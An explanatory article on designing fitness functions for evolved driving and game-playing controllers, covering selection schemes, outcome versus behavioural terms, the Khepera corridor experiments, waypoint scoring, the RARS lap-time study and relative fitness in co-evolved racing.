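# Fitness functions for game-playing and driving controllers: how to define and penalise behaviour

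## What a fitness function is and how a search uses it

A fitness function is a rule that gives each candidate solution a score or a rank so that an automatic search can choose among them. The term comes from evolutionary computation, a family of search methods loosely modelled on natural selection. Here the candidates are controllers, which are programs that turn what a car or a game player senses into actions. For example, a controller might be a neural network that reads the distances to the edges of a track and outputs a steering angle. The search generates controllers more or less at random, tests them and builds on those with the highest scores. Because nobody programs the driving directly, the score has to include everything the designer wants from a controller.

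The method appeals to people who can recognise good behaviour but cannot write it down. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, a survey of work with real robots, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) observe that designers of autonomous robots know what task they want a robot to perform, but not how it will perform it. They add that in complex tasks the fitness function is often what limits the quality of the controllers.

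### One generation, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm starts from a population of random controllers, usually a few hundred. If the controllers are neural networks, each member is a list of numbers, the connection weights of one network. To score a member, the algorithm builds the network, lets it control a simulated car or a game character for a while, and computes a number from what happened. Each such run is called a trial. The article *Evolutionary robotics* describes a typical case, in which a small robot moves through a maze and its fitness depends on how far from the exit it ends up.

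The algorithm then selects parents, favouring high scores, and copies them. It varies the copies by mutation, which changes a few entries at random, and by crossover, which joins part of one parent's list to part of another's. The altered copies make up the next generation (some versions also carry over the best few parents unchanged), and the cycle repeats with new trials. The search stops after a fixed number of trials or when a controller is good enough.

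*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 2011) gives a toy problem small enough to follow by hand. An agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid and can move only right or down. Each square has a payoff between −5 and 4, and the trial ends when the agent steps off the grid. A controller is a table with one entry, "right" or "down", for each of the 25 squares, so there are 2²⁵ possible controllers, about 33.6 million. The example population holds five of them, with total payoffs of 8, 9, 11, 16 and 17, where 17 is the highest total possible. The controllers that score 16 and 17 take the same route as far as the middle square, where one goes right and the other goes down. A single mutation to the entry for that square would turn the 16 into a 17.

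Local optima often make the best controller hard to find. Researchers picture the set of all possible controllers as a fitness landscape, in which height stands for fitness and controllers that differ by a small mutation lie side by side. A local optimum is a hilltop that is not the highest one. Every small change to the controller there makes it worse, although a better controller exists further away. An example is a slow, safe driver whose slightly faster variants all crash.

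A search also struggles when all the controllers get the same score. If every controller in the first population leaves the road at the first bend and scores zero, there are no differences in score for selection to act on. This is known as the bootstrap problem. A plateau in the later generations has a different cause. Nelson and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the fitness function no longer detects differences between the controllers, though a population stuck at a local optimum would produce the same flat curve.

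### Searching while the game is running

All of this happens before anyone puts the controller to use. Other methods search during play. Rolling-horizon evolution, which dates from 2013, runs a small evolutionary algorithm at every step of a game, and what it evolves is a plan, a sequence of (say) ten actions. Gaina, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, describe the basic procedure:

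1. The program takes the current state of the game and draws a population of random plans.
2. It plays each plan out in a forward model, a simulator that computes the next state from a state and an action.
3. An evaluation function scores the state in which the plan ends. That value is the plan's fitness.
4. Selection, crossover and mutation produce new plans, which the program scores in the same way, until the time runs out. The usual allowance is 40 milliseconds.
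5. The program plays the first action of the best plan. In the new state it starts over, so the planning window moves forward by one step, which is why the horizon "rolls".

The search has a tight limit on computation. *Statistical Tree-based Population Seeding for Rolling Horizon EAs in General Video Game* (2020) allows 900 calls of the forward model per decision in its experiments, which is enough for 90 plans of ten actions.

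The evaluation function that Gaina and colleagues use gives 1 to a plan that ends in a win, 0 to a plan that ends in a loss, and the game's own score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to any other plan. A plan that collects many points but ends in a loss therefore gets 0. If plans are ten steps long, a win eleven steps away adds nothing to a plan's value unless the score changes on the way there.

Monte Carlo tree search, long the leading method in general video game playing, relies on the same two components. It grows a tree of possible action sequences from the current state, simulates them with the forward model, averages the results on each branch and runs more of its simulations on branches with good averages.

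The search itself perhaps contributes less to such a player's skill than one would think. Gaina and colleagues report from earlier work that larger populations and longer plans generally improved play across several games, even at the extreme of random search, where the program draws plans at random and keeps the one with the highest value. Random search leaves only the forward model and the evaluation function to guide play. An error in the evaluation function also takes effect sooner than one in an ordinary fitness function, because it changes the next move, whereas a controller evolved beforehand can be inspected before anyone relies on it.

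The two kinds of search can be nested. In the same work, an outer optimiser chose the rolling-horizon player's settings, such as population size and plan length, according to how well the player performed in 20 games. Within each game, the player still scored its plans with the three-line rule. The designer of a nested search therefore has to get two fitness functions right, and they may reward different behaviour.

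### The score of a trial and the fitness of a controller

A trial has a score and a controller has a fitness, and it helps to keep the two apart. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write G for the score of one trial and J for the score of a controller. J is the expected value of G, the average over all the starting positions, traffic and luck that the controller might meet. Nobody can observe that average directly. A search estimates it by running n trials and taking the mean:

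J ≈ (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n

In the grid world, one trial is enough because the same table always produces the same route. Most games and all traffic involve chance, so a single trial there is only a sample. Suppose a driver covers 800 metres in one trial, 820 in the next and 90 in a third, where it meets an awkward junction. Its estimated fitness is the mean, 570 metres, which matches none of the three trials.

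Several fields have encountered this problem and use different terms for it, which Knox and colleagues compare roughly as follows.

| Field | Score of a whole trial | Score of a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | return | reward |
| Motion planning, control theory | cost, with the sign reversed | cost, with the sign reversed |
| Evolutionary algorithms | fitness | no term |
| Utility theory | utility | no term |
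| Optimisation | objective | no term |

"Fitness" usually means the mean over several trials, or even the expected value J itself, so it is not quite the same as "return". Planners minimise a cost, whereas the others in the table normally maximise a score. If someone copies a cost term from a planning paper into a fitness function without flipping the sign, the search will favour controllers that maximise whatever the term counts.

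### What reinforcement learning receives and evolution does not

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its word for a controller is "policy". Most of its algorithms use the reward that arrives after each step, and they use it to judge single decisions. Q-learning is the best-known example. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total payoff from taking that action there and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

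Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of each correction.

In the grid world, the square in the second column and second row is directly above the −5 payoff. Its correct Q-values are 15 for "right" and 8 for "down", so the algorithm learns that going down there is seven points worse than going right. Evolution doesn't compute this difference. Controllers that go down from that square tend to finish with lower totals and leave fewer offspring, so the bad entry gradually disappears along with them. Moriarty and colleagues call this implicit credit assignment.

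The textbook section *Evolutionary Algorithms* argues that evolution uses experience very wastefully, because it judges the policy as a whole only after the agent has finished, even though the agent could have learned something from a single bad move.

A single score for the whole trial is sometimes more useful than rewards at each step. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained controllers for Atari games and simulated robots with a method that received only one number per trial, so the timing of rewards within a trial did not matter. They also argue that in policy-gradient methods, a common form of reinforcement learning, the noise in the learning signal grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, unless the algorithm discounts later rewards or estimates their value in advance. Both remedies can bias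 the result. The noise in their own method does not grow with trial length in this way. However, the method needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm of that period, on most Atari games.

The practical difference is that a fitness function can use facts known only after the trial ends, such as the lap time or the winner, without dividing them among the steps. Many fitness functions still add up per-step rewards. Such a sum is equivalent to a return, and a badly chosen reward causes the same problems in both. Knox and colleagues accordingly say that their criticism of reward functions for driving applies to cost functions and performance metrics in general.

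### When only the order of the scores matters

Whether the size of a score matters, or only its place in the order, depends on how the search selects parents. In tournament selection the algorithm draws a few controllers at random and the best of them becomes a parent. In selection proportional to fitness, also called roulette selection, each controller's chance is its share of the total:

P(i) = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

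If two controllers score 1 and 2, a tournament between them always picks the better one, and it still does if they score 101 and 102. Proportional selection picks the better one with probability 2/3 (0.67) in the first case but 102/203 (0.502) in the second. Adding 100 to both scores, perhaps as a bonus that every controller gets for starting the engine, therefore removes almost all of the preference for the better one. The formula also fails when scores are negative, which can easily happen once the designer starts subtracting penalties.

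Over many generations the effect is large. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived equations for how fast selection spreads a better type without mutation or crossover. For a population of 200 where one controller scores 2 and the rest score 1, the equations predict that the better type passes half the population after 8 generations under proportional selection. With scores of 102 and 101, it takes 538. Tournaments of two take 8 generations in both cases. The equations leave out chance, which in the slow case would probably have eliminated the single good copy long before then. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, study this kind of chance effect, called genetic drift, and still count proportional selection among the widely used methods.

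Rank selection sorts the controllers by score and gives each a chance of selection that depends only on its position. Goldberg and Deb show that the most common form, linear ranking, performs the same in expectation as tournaments of two, and they list its even, controllable selection pressure as one of its advantages. Ranking ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Among the five controllers in the grid world, it treats the gap between 16 and 17 the same as the gap between 11 and 16. This can help when a few scores are extremely high. Salimans and colleagues converted returns into ranks before each update for this reason, and found that this also made the search less likely to settle in a local optimum early on.

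The sizes of fitness values still matter when a designer uses tournaments or ranks. If the fitness function adds several terms, such as distance covered and damage to the car, their relative sizes determine which controller scores higher. Sizes also matter when scores are averaged over trials. Suppose controller A scores 5 in both of its trials and controller B scores 0 and 9. A has the higher mean, 5 against 4.5. Squaring every trial score keeps the trials in the same order but changes the means to 25 for A and 40.5 for B, so B wins the tournament.

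## Choosing what to measure: results or ways of behaving

The designer of a fitness function has to decide early whether to score what a controller achieves or how it acts. For a racing controller, one function might count the metres covered along the track in a minute. Another might give points for staying near the middle of the road, steering smoothly and braking before bends. The distance covered is an outcome term, because it measures what the controller achieved, regardless of how. The points for road position, steering and braking are behavioural terms. Nelson and colleagues, who draw this distinction, call outcome terms "aggregate terms".

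Every behavioural term encodes the designer's assumption about the best way to do the task. A correct assumption leaves the search with less to discover, but the search will favour controllers that conform to the assumption even if it is wrong.

### Seven classes of fitness function

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes according to how much knowledge of the solution the designer builds in. Their examples are mostly small wheeled and legged robots, but the examples below apply the classes to cars and games.

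| Class | Knowledge built in | Driving or game example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | very high | Score a driver by how closely its steering matches a recording of a human on the same road |
| Behavioural | high | Score a driver for turning whenever its front sensor reports something close |
| Functional incremental | moderate to high | Score lane keeping first, then change the function to score overtaking |
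| Tailored | moderate | Score distance along the track, plus time spent pointing along the road |
| Environmental incremental | moderate | Score lap time throughout, but move from an oval to circuits with tighter bends |
| Competitive | very low to moderate | Score a fighting-game player by its results against others in the population |
| Aggregate | very low | Give a platform-game player 1 for finishing the level and 0 otherwise |

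A training-data function needs a full set of right answers, and Nelson and colleagues say that anyone who knew enough to assemble one for a complex task could write a conventional controller instead. A behavioural function needs less, but it selects for something narrower than the task. With the function in the table, drivers learn to turn when the front sensor fires, which is only one way to avoid collisions. When the survey appeared, behavioural and tailored functions were by far the largest group, and designers mostly arrived at them by trial and error.

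The classification depends on how one states the task. Distance covered is a pure outcome if the task is to get moving, but only a partial measure if the task is to reach a particular place. Nelson and colleagues point out that even measuring straight-line closeness to a goal assumes nearer is always better, which can fail among walls and corridors. It would also fail on a race track with a hairpin, where a car entering the bend may be a few metres from a stretch of road it will not reach for another half a minute. The seven classes also leave out the knowledge designers build in when they choose the sensors, the training environment and the starting positions.

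### The argument for outcome terms in complex tasks

Nelson and colleagues think that complex behaviour will require outcome terms in some form. A behavioural term can only describe a way of doing the task that the designer has already thought of, so selection on such terms mainly tunes the designer's own strategy. This matters little for a simple task. But if a task is too complicated for anyone to work out in advance, the designer doesn't know which ways of acting deserve points, and rewarding guesses may exclude the solutions that work. The designer can still score success, because it can be recognised without knowing how to achieve it.

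The survey contains some support for this. One group evolved a gait for a legged robot by multiplying four terms for leg strides, excess motor current, body tilt and scraping the belly on the floor. Another group scored only the distance walked on a treadmill and had a working gait for a six-legged robot after 23 generations. A third group scored only average speed and evolved gaits for Sony's robot dog AIBO that were 20% faster than the best hand-tuned ones.

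Some harder tasks show the same pattern. In one, a robot with a gripper had to find pegs and drop them outside an arena. Nolfi's 1997 version used a scoring procedure so detailed that it allowed only one overall solution. A later version, run only in simulation, scored just the time left when the robot finished, although the researchers made the environment harder in stages. In another task, a robot had to visit three places in a fixed order. Its designers gave 1 point for each visit in sequence and deducted 1 for each visit out of sequence. They still added a behavioural rule that gave −30 to robots that only spun on the spot.

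None of this tests the claim about truly complex behaviour. The most advanced robots in the survey coordinated three or four simple skills, and Nelson and colleagues concede that most of the tasks were easy enough for plain outcome scoring to work. They also note that most failed experiments have gone unpublished. In practice, outcome terms also give weak signals, so researchers often average them over several trials, and in a hard task the whole first population may score zero (the bootstrap problem).

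### A behavioural function worked through

A much-imitated function for a wheeled robot shows in detail what behavioural terms do. Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, evolved neural networks to drive Khepera, a round robot 55 mm across with two motorised wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors. It had to keep moving around a narrow, looping corridor without hitting the walls. At each step it earned

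Φ = V · (1 − √Δv) · (1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their speeds, and i is the strongest reading from any proximity sensor. All three run from 0 to 1, and a higher i means a closer wall. The fitness of a controller is the average of Φ over its trial.

| What the robot does | V | Δv | i | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at full speed in the open | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
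| Spins on the spot at full speed in the open | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives straight at half speed near a wall | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The speed factor V excludes standing still, which would otherwise be the surest way to avoid collisions. The straightness factor, 1 − √Δv, excludes spinning safely in place with the wheels turning fast in opposite directions. The proximity factor, 1 − i, excludes driving up against a wall, where the wheels might keep turning and V might stay high. Floreano and Mondada multiplied the factors, so a robot standing still in the open scores 0, whereas adding them would give it 2 out of a possible 3.

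Spinning scores zero only at full speed. If V doesn't depend on which way the wheels turn, spinning at half speed scores 0.5 × (1 − √0.5), or about 0.15.

The function also penalises harmless behaviour. Because of the square root, a wheel-speed difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 20%, even where the corridor bends and the robot has to turn. Nelson and colleagues list a later variant that squares the difference instead, which reduces this penalty to less than 0.2%. The proximity factor lowers the score when the robot is near a wall, whether or not it touches the wall. This would penalise a robot that cut close to the inside of a bend, as racing drivers do, or one that found its way by following a wall at a small constant distance. A car driven in traffic under the same function would score zero while it waited at a red light.

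Floreano and Mondada wanted the robot to maximise "some sort of exploration measure", but none of the three factors in their fitness function measures exploration, so a robot that keeps circling the same corridor scores as well as one that explores new ground.

The robots nevertheless evolved some behaviour that the function did not specify. Khepera can drive equally fast in both directions, and Φ has an equal maximum for each. In all the experiments the robots evolved to drive with the side that carries six of the eight sensors in front, since those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners. Their top speed also evolved to 48 mm per second, although the motors could reach 80. The controller updated its sensors and motors only every 300 milliseconds, so at full speed the robot would have moved 24 mm between updates, in a corridor that left roughly 12 to 32 mm on either side.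 The robot drove almost optimally after about 50 generations, each of which took 39 minutes on the real robot.

In a second experiment, reported in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada gave the search more freedom by dropping the straightness factor. They kept only V · (1 − i), knowing that a robot could now score reasonably well by spinning far from the walls. They gave Khepera a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps and put a charging area under a light in one corner of the arena. The function had no term for reaching the charging area, and the robot earned nothing while on it. But recharging could extend a trial from 50 steps to as many as 150, and the robot scored at every step spent elsewhere. The robots learned to return to the charger periodically. Both remaining factors are behavioural terms, so the pressure to recharge came from the rules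 of the trial, under which a robot that ran out of power stopped scoring, and the researchers did not have to decide how many points a visit to the charger was worth.

### Fitness space

Those two experiments differed in more than whether they measured outcomes or behaviour. Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* compares fitness functions along three scales, together called fitness space. Nolfi and Floreano's book *Evolutionary Robotics* (2000) also presents the idea.

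One scale for classifying fitness terms runs from functional to behavioural. A functional term measures how the controller works inside, such as the frequency at which a walking robot's leg controller oscillates. A behavioural term measures the effects, such as the distance walked. Nelson and colleagues instead use "behavioural" for the way the robot acts, and would normally call distance walked an outcome term. Floreano and Urzelai prefer to measure effects because a functional score can stay high while the robot gets worse. If a wheel wears down, for example, the robot drifts to one side, but a score based only on the controller's internal workings doesn't reflect the drift.

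The explicit–implicit scale describes how many constraints the designer imposes. Floreano and Urzelai suggest counting the function's components as a rough indicator. The corridor function has three and the charger function has two. An extreme implicit case is a simulated ecosystem in which creatures reproduce whenever their energy passes a threshold.

Finally, a term is internal if the robot can measure it with its own sensors and external if measuring it requires outside equipment. The difference is easy to overlook in a simulator, where the program can look up the exact distance from a car to every obstacle. A designer who scores controllers on that distance and later wants to continue the evolution on a real vehicle will need an instrument to measure it. Every term in the corridor function is internal, because Floreano and Mondada wanted the robot to be able to assess itself anywhere.

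Floreano and Urzelai's own experiment lies towards the behavioural, implicit and internal ends. A Khepera robot had to cross a black patch to switch on a light, then drive to a grey patch under the light and stay there. Its fitness was the share of 500 steps spent on the grey patch with the light on, with no credit for finding the switch. The best controllers, whose connection weights changed during the trial, reached about 0.6 and drove fairly directly from switch to light. Controllers with fixed weights reached about 0.5 and mostly looped around the arena, crossing both patches on the way. An outcome score like this rewards both methods, based only on how long the robot spends on the grey patch with the light on.

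To show how the scales work, Floreano and Urzelai invent two functions for a walking robot. One combines a prescribed leg rhythm with distance covered and a reading from a bump sensor under the belly. The other adds up only motor activity and the belly reading. The second is more implicit, internal and behavioural, but they say it may well produce robots that "dance" without getting anywhere. A function can therefore lie close to the recommended corner of fitness space without measuring the task. Floreano and Urzelai offer the framework for describing and comparing functions and say that it is not a method for writing one.

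### Comparing the classes on the same robot

Few researchers have run different kinds of function on the same robot and task. Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis, in *An Empirical Study for Fitness Function Selection in Fuzzy Logic Controllers*, did so in 2006. A fuzzy logic controller follows if–then rules with vague terms such as "close" or "far left", and numerical curves define how well a given distance counts as "close". The researchers wrote the rules by hand and let evolution adjust only the curves. In each trial a small real robot had 30 seconds to reach a target among fixed obstacles. They evolved it for 80 generations under each of three functions:

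- The aggregate function scored only how near the robot finished to the target, relative to where it had started.
- The behavioural function multiplied wheel speed by the free space that three sensors reported, and ignored the target.
- The tailored function added nearness to the target and free space.

They then tested the best controller from each function on four navigation problems. Their efficiency score, with a maximum of 4, combined nearness to the target, time taken, free space and speed. The tailored function's controller averaged 3.790, the aggregate function's 3.786 and the behavioural function's 3.737.

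Doitsidis and Tsourveloudis conclude that the tailored type suits this task best, but its lead of 0.004 is too small to support that. They report no repeat runs, and chance could easily reorder the three functions. They print identical raw measurements for the second and third tests although the efficiency scores differ, so there is probably a misprint. They also penalised robots stuck at an obstacle under all three functions, so the aggregate function was no longer purely aggregate. The ranking also depends on how performance is scored, because the behavioural function comes first if the component for nearness to the target is left out.

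Robots evolved without any score for the target still came within about 6 to 11 cm of it. This is probably because the hand-written rules took the target's direction as an input, so the robots were already steering towards it before evolution began. The choice of fitness function matters less when so much of the solution is already in the controller.

Nelson and colleagues cite another comparison, in which researchers evolved a box-pushing robot under four fitness functions. The simplest was the distance the box had moved minus half the robot's final distance from the box. The others used step-by-step changes, sensor readings or wheel speeds. All four produced reasonably competent robots and the simplest produced the best, but again the result was not statistically strong.

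### When to measure outcomes and when to measure behaviour

These experiments are too weak to establish "measure outcomes, not methods" as a general rule. The argument for it is strongest when success is easy to measure, at least a few early controllers achieve some success, and it doesn't matter how they do so. Lap time on an empty circuit meets these conditions. Adding points for staying near the middle of the road would favour slower laps whenever the fastest line runs along the edge.

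Measuring only results fails when the designer also cares how the controller behaves. Passengers care how a taxi brakes, and a game character meant to pass for human must move like a human. Nelson and colleagues describe a two-legged robot whose designers subtracted points for downward movement of the torso because they wanted a smoother walk. Rewarding distance alone can produce a robot that crawls, as Floreano and Urzelai warn, and that is a failure if the designer wanted it to walk.

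Behavioural terms are also useful when the outcome that matters is rare. A driver that crashes in one trial out of a thousand has a 98% chance of completing 20 trials without a crash, so a search that scores only crashes usually cannot tell it from a driver that never crashes. The distance a driver keeps from other cars varies even between trials without a crash, so it can separate the two much sooner. This works only if close passes predict crashes, which the designer has to check separately.

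A designer who is unsure about a behavioural term can imagine a controller that does well on everything else but scores badly on that term. If the designer would reject it, as most people would reject a punctual taxi that brakes violently at every light, the term belongs to the intended objective. If not, the term is a guess about how to achieve the objective. It may still help early in the search, but it is worth rerunning the search without it and comparing the results on the outcome alone. The proximity factor in the corridor function looks like such a guess, because a robot that passes a centimetre from the wall has still avoided it. But the extra margin may have been worthwhile for a robot that could react only every 300 milliseconds.

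## Measuring success in games

A designer could measure several outcomes in a race alone, and these can rank drivers differently. Outcome terms are therefore less straightforward for games than they seem, even though most games already keep score. For example, four drivers might be tested on a 1,000-metre track with a time limit of 60 seconds. The track has a marker, called a waypoint, every 200 metres, and the car has to reach these in the right order. The opponent completes the lap in 45 seconds.

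| Driver | What happens | Distance | Waypoints passed | Lap time | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crashes early | 390 m | 1 | none | lost |
| B | Drives slowly and runs out of time | 950 m | 4 | none | lost |
| C | Finishes with two seconds left and drives on | 1,035 m | 5 | 58 s | lost |
| D | Finishes fast, then crashes 20 m past the line | 1,020 m | 5 | 40 s | won |

The race result separates D from the others but gives A, B and C the same score. If no controller in the first population can win, scoring by race result leads to the bootstrap problem. Lap time can rank only C and D. Distance ranks all four, but it puts C above D because D crashes and covers no ground in the last 20 seconds. That order suits a designer who wants a car that keeps going, but not one who wants the fastest single lap. None of these measures accounts for damage or time spent off the track unless it slows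 the car down.

Togelius (2007), in *Optimization, Imitation and Innovation*, argues that a game's own score makes a simple fitness function, since a good game lets a complete novice make some progress and then gets harder. In Cellz, one of the games in his thesis, single-celled creatures spend energy to accelerate and gain it by eating. The score is the total energy at the end, so wasteful movement lowers it without a separate penalty. If a puzzle is scored only on whether the player solves it, a solution in 20 moves counts the same as one in 200, so a designer who cares about efficiency has to count the moves as well.

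A controller can score more points without winning more games. For example, a chess program scored only on captured pieces might give up a winning attack to take a pawn.

### Waypoints and the distance between them

In Togelius's track-racing game, a simulated toy car has 700 time steps to get as far round a walled track as it can. The car earns 1/n for passing each of the track's n waypoints, so a full lap is worth 1. Tracks often have between five and ten waypoints, and on most tracks a score between 2 and 3 is possible. Only the next waypoint counts, so a car can't earn points by driving back and forth over the same one.

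A plain count of waypoints is coarse. Driver A in the example passed one waypoint and drove another 190 metres, but gets the same count as a driver that crashed 10 metres after the first waypoint. In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas added progress towards the next waypoint to smooth the fitness function. If each waypoint is worth 1, as it was in that early version of the game, A scores 1.95 and the other driver 1.05. The difference matters most at the start of a search, when a typical improvement gets the car a little further along the track but seldom as far as another waypoint.

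The smoothing requires defining "towards". One car drove into a walled box in the middle of the track and raised its score by getting close to some waypoints without going round the wall.

The best cars in these experiments completed more than three laps in 500 steps. They cut corners very close and, according to Togelius, hit walls only where the rebound helped them. The fitness function measured only progress round the track, so it did not penalise useful collisions.

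Starting every trial from the same place also hid most of the disadvantage of driving without wall sensors. With a fixed start, the best controllers averaged 11.76 waypoints without wall sensors and 13.59 with the full set of sensors. When starting positions and headings varied, the averages fell to 7.02 and 12.4.

### Distance against lap time: the RARS experiment

Shichel and Sipper (2011), in *GP-RARS*, tried two measures of success on the same racing task. RARS, the Robot Auto Racing Simulator, is an open-source game in which programs race each other. About 20 times per simulated second, it passes the driver program information such as the car's speed and the road's curvature, and the program returns a desired speed and wheel angle. Shichel and Sipper used genetic programming, which breeds small programs, to produce drivers made of two formulas, one for speed and one for steering.

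Their first fitness function, Race Distance, was the distance in feet that the car covered in 250 seconds of game time. The second, Modified Race Time, was a rule for comparing drivers:

1. A driver that completes the lap beats one that does not.
2. If both complete it, the shorter lap time wins.
3. If neither completes it, the one that got further wins.

Shichel and Sipper wanted the fastest single lap. Their rule ranks drivers by lap time and uses distance only to rank those that can't finish a lap. A similar rule would suit puzzles, with the number of moves in place of lap time. Such a rule ranks candidates without giving them a numerical score, so it works with tournament selection but not with proportional selection.

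A designer who needs a number can score a driver that doesn't finish by the fraction of the lap it covered, and a driver that finishes by 1 + (T − t)/T, where t is its lap time and T is the time limit. The four drivers in the example then score 0.39, 0.95, 1.03 and 1.33, the same order the rule gives. Averaging over trials can rank a driver that sometimes finishes below one that never does. A driver that alternates between D's lap and A's crash averages 0.86, less than B's 0.95. The designer has to decide how much an occasional fast lap is worth.

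Shichel and Sipper ran the search ten times with each function, using a population of 250 and up to 255 generations per run. Every trial took place on a copy of the Sepang circuit, which has straights, U-turns, and sharp and moderate bends. From the best run under each function, they raced every driver in the last generation ten times and kept the one with the best average lap time. Using lap time for the final choice in both cases may have narrowed the gap between the two functions.

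| Test | Driver evolved on Race Distance | Driver evolved on Modified Race Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sepang, average lap over 100 races | 160.9 s | 159.8 s |
| Points over 16 unseen tracks, one lap, alone | 186 | 215 |
| Points over the same 16 tracks, three laps, with other cars | 168.2 | 242.4 |
| Unseen track "oval" | 31.0 s | 30.7 s |
| Unseen track "clkwis" | 37.7 s | 36.5 s |
| Unseen track "v01" | 37.9 s | 35.0 s |
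| Unseen track "v03" | 55.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Unseen track "complex" | 199.4 s | 204.4 s |

Both evolved drivers did well against the 12 hand-written ones. The best hand-written driver, Vector, also took 160.9 seconds at Sepang, and it won the single-lap contest on the 16 unseen tracks with 229 points. The two evolved drivers came second and third. With other cars on the track, the driver evolved on Modified Race Time came first and the other evolved driver fourth, even though neither had any information about nearby cars.

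Modified Race Time does better on most of these tests, but the evidence that it is the better fitness function is weak. Shichel and Sipper compare one driver from each set of ten runs and don't report how the other 18 runs turned out. A lucky run could explain the 1.1-second difference at Sepang. On the 16 unseen tracks, the Modified Race Time driver ranked above the other on nine and below it on seven.

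The choice of training track had a much larger effect. Shichel and Sipper also evolved drivers on v01, a fairly simple track. The best of them lapped v01 in 34.1 seconds, faster than either driver in the table, but took 71.7 seconds on clkwis and 90.0 on v03, and couldn't complete a lap of Sepang. Togelius found the same kind of specialisation in his own game, where a controller that drove 2.37 laps on the track it had evolved on never completed more than 0.2 of a lap on the other seven. A lap time on one track therefore partly measures how well the driver is adapted to that track.

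Neither RARS function tested endurance. Even the 250 seconds of Race Distance allowed only about a lap and a half at the drivers' speed. Both drivers picked up a little damage on each lap, so they broke down every time in longer races.

### Scoring a driver against its opponent

With two cars on the track, a designer can score a driver's own progress, called absolute fitness, or its lead over the opponent, called relative fitness:

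relative fitness = own progress − opponent's progress

Relative fitness is the distance a driver covers minus the distance its opponent covers, so pushing the opponent back counts as much as moving forward. A driver that completes 2 laps while its opponent completes 1.9 has a relative fitness of 0.1. A driver that completes only half a lap but holds its opponent to a tenth of a lap scores higher, at 0.4.

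In *Evolutionary car racing videos* (Togelius, 2006), evolved cars that were rewarded for being in front, regardless of how far along the track they were, often crashed into each other on purpose and tried to force each other off the track. Cars rewarded for getting far along the track usually avoided collisions.

Togelius and Lucas (2006), in *Arms races and car races*, explored the range between the two, and Togelius gives the details in his thesis. Each controller raced others from its own population on three tracks. The search rescaled both kinds of fitness to lie between −1 and 1 and combined them:

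fitness = p · absolute + (1 − p) · relative

Here p is the weight on absolute fitness. Evolution ran ten times for each of five values of p, with 200 generations per run. The best controllers then drove alone, against others evolved with the same p, and against ten controllers evolved with no other car on the track. The figures are average laps in 700 steps.

| p | Alone | Against a car from the same group | Against a solo-evolved car | The solo-evolved car in that race |
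|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 0.25 | 2.09 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 1.56 | 1.32 | 1.74 |
| 0.75 | 2.32 | 1.44 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.51 |

Controllers evolved with p at 0 or 0.25 often provoked collisions. In races within their own group, they covered about half a lap less than the others, because one or both cars ended up against a wall or facing the wrong way.

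Their aggression didn't make them better at winning. All five groups lost on average to the solo-evolved cars, which had never met an opponent but often outran them. The group selected purely on its own progress lost by the least, 0.10 laps, while the group selected purely on its lead lost by 0.27. These differences are small compared with the variation between races, so they don't show that absolute fitness produces better racers. But they are a reason to test relative fitness against opponents from outside the group before trusting it, even when winning is the only objective.

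Whether relative fitness is appropriate depends on the game. In boxing or a fighting game, hindering the opponent is most of the task. In a race it may be a foul, in which case the designer has to penalise it in the fitness function.

### When the opponents evolve too

The opponents in that experiment came from the same population, so they changed as the search went on. This arrangement, called competitive co-evolution, is attractive for games because opponents of similar skill are always available and somebody wins even in the first generation. The task then gets harder as the players improve.

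When controllers are scored against others in their own generation, scores from different generations aren't comparable. A driver that wins half its races in generation 200 may be much better than one that won half in generation 1, or it may only have kept pace with opponents that learned nothing useful. If fitness is a car's lead over its opponent, the average over both cars is always zero, so it can't show whether driving has improved. Brandeis University's *Absolute or Relative Fitness* describes how defining fitness as success within the current generation makes general improvement hard to measure.

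One remedy is to keep some opponents fixed and use them only for measurement. *The 2007 IEEE CEC simulated car racing competition* (Togelius, Lucas and colleagues, 2008) describes such a score for a game without walls, in which cars race to waypoints that appear at random. The organisers ran each entry 500 times alone, 500 times against a weak hand-written driver and 500 times against a stronger one, and averaged the number of waypoints it reached. The weak driver always headed for the current waypoint, while the stronger one went to wait near the next if the other car was closer to the current one. An entry had to do well in all three conditions, so it couldn't rely on the habits of a single opponent.

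The designer also has to decide how many matches to run. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, in which evolved vehicles chase each other, describes several ways to arrange them.

With a population of 128, playing everyone against everyone takes 8,128 matches per generation, giving each player five opponents takes 640, and a knockout tournament takes 127. But in a knockout, half the players go out after one match, and a good player who meets a better one in the first round scores no higher than the worst. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, each player met a fixed number of existing players.

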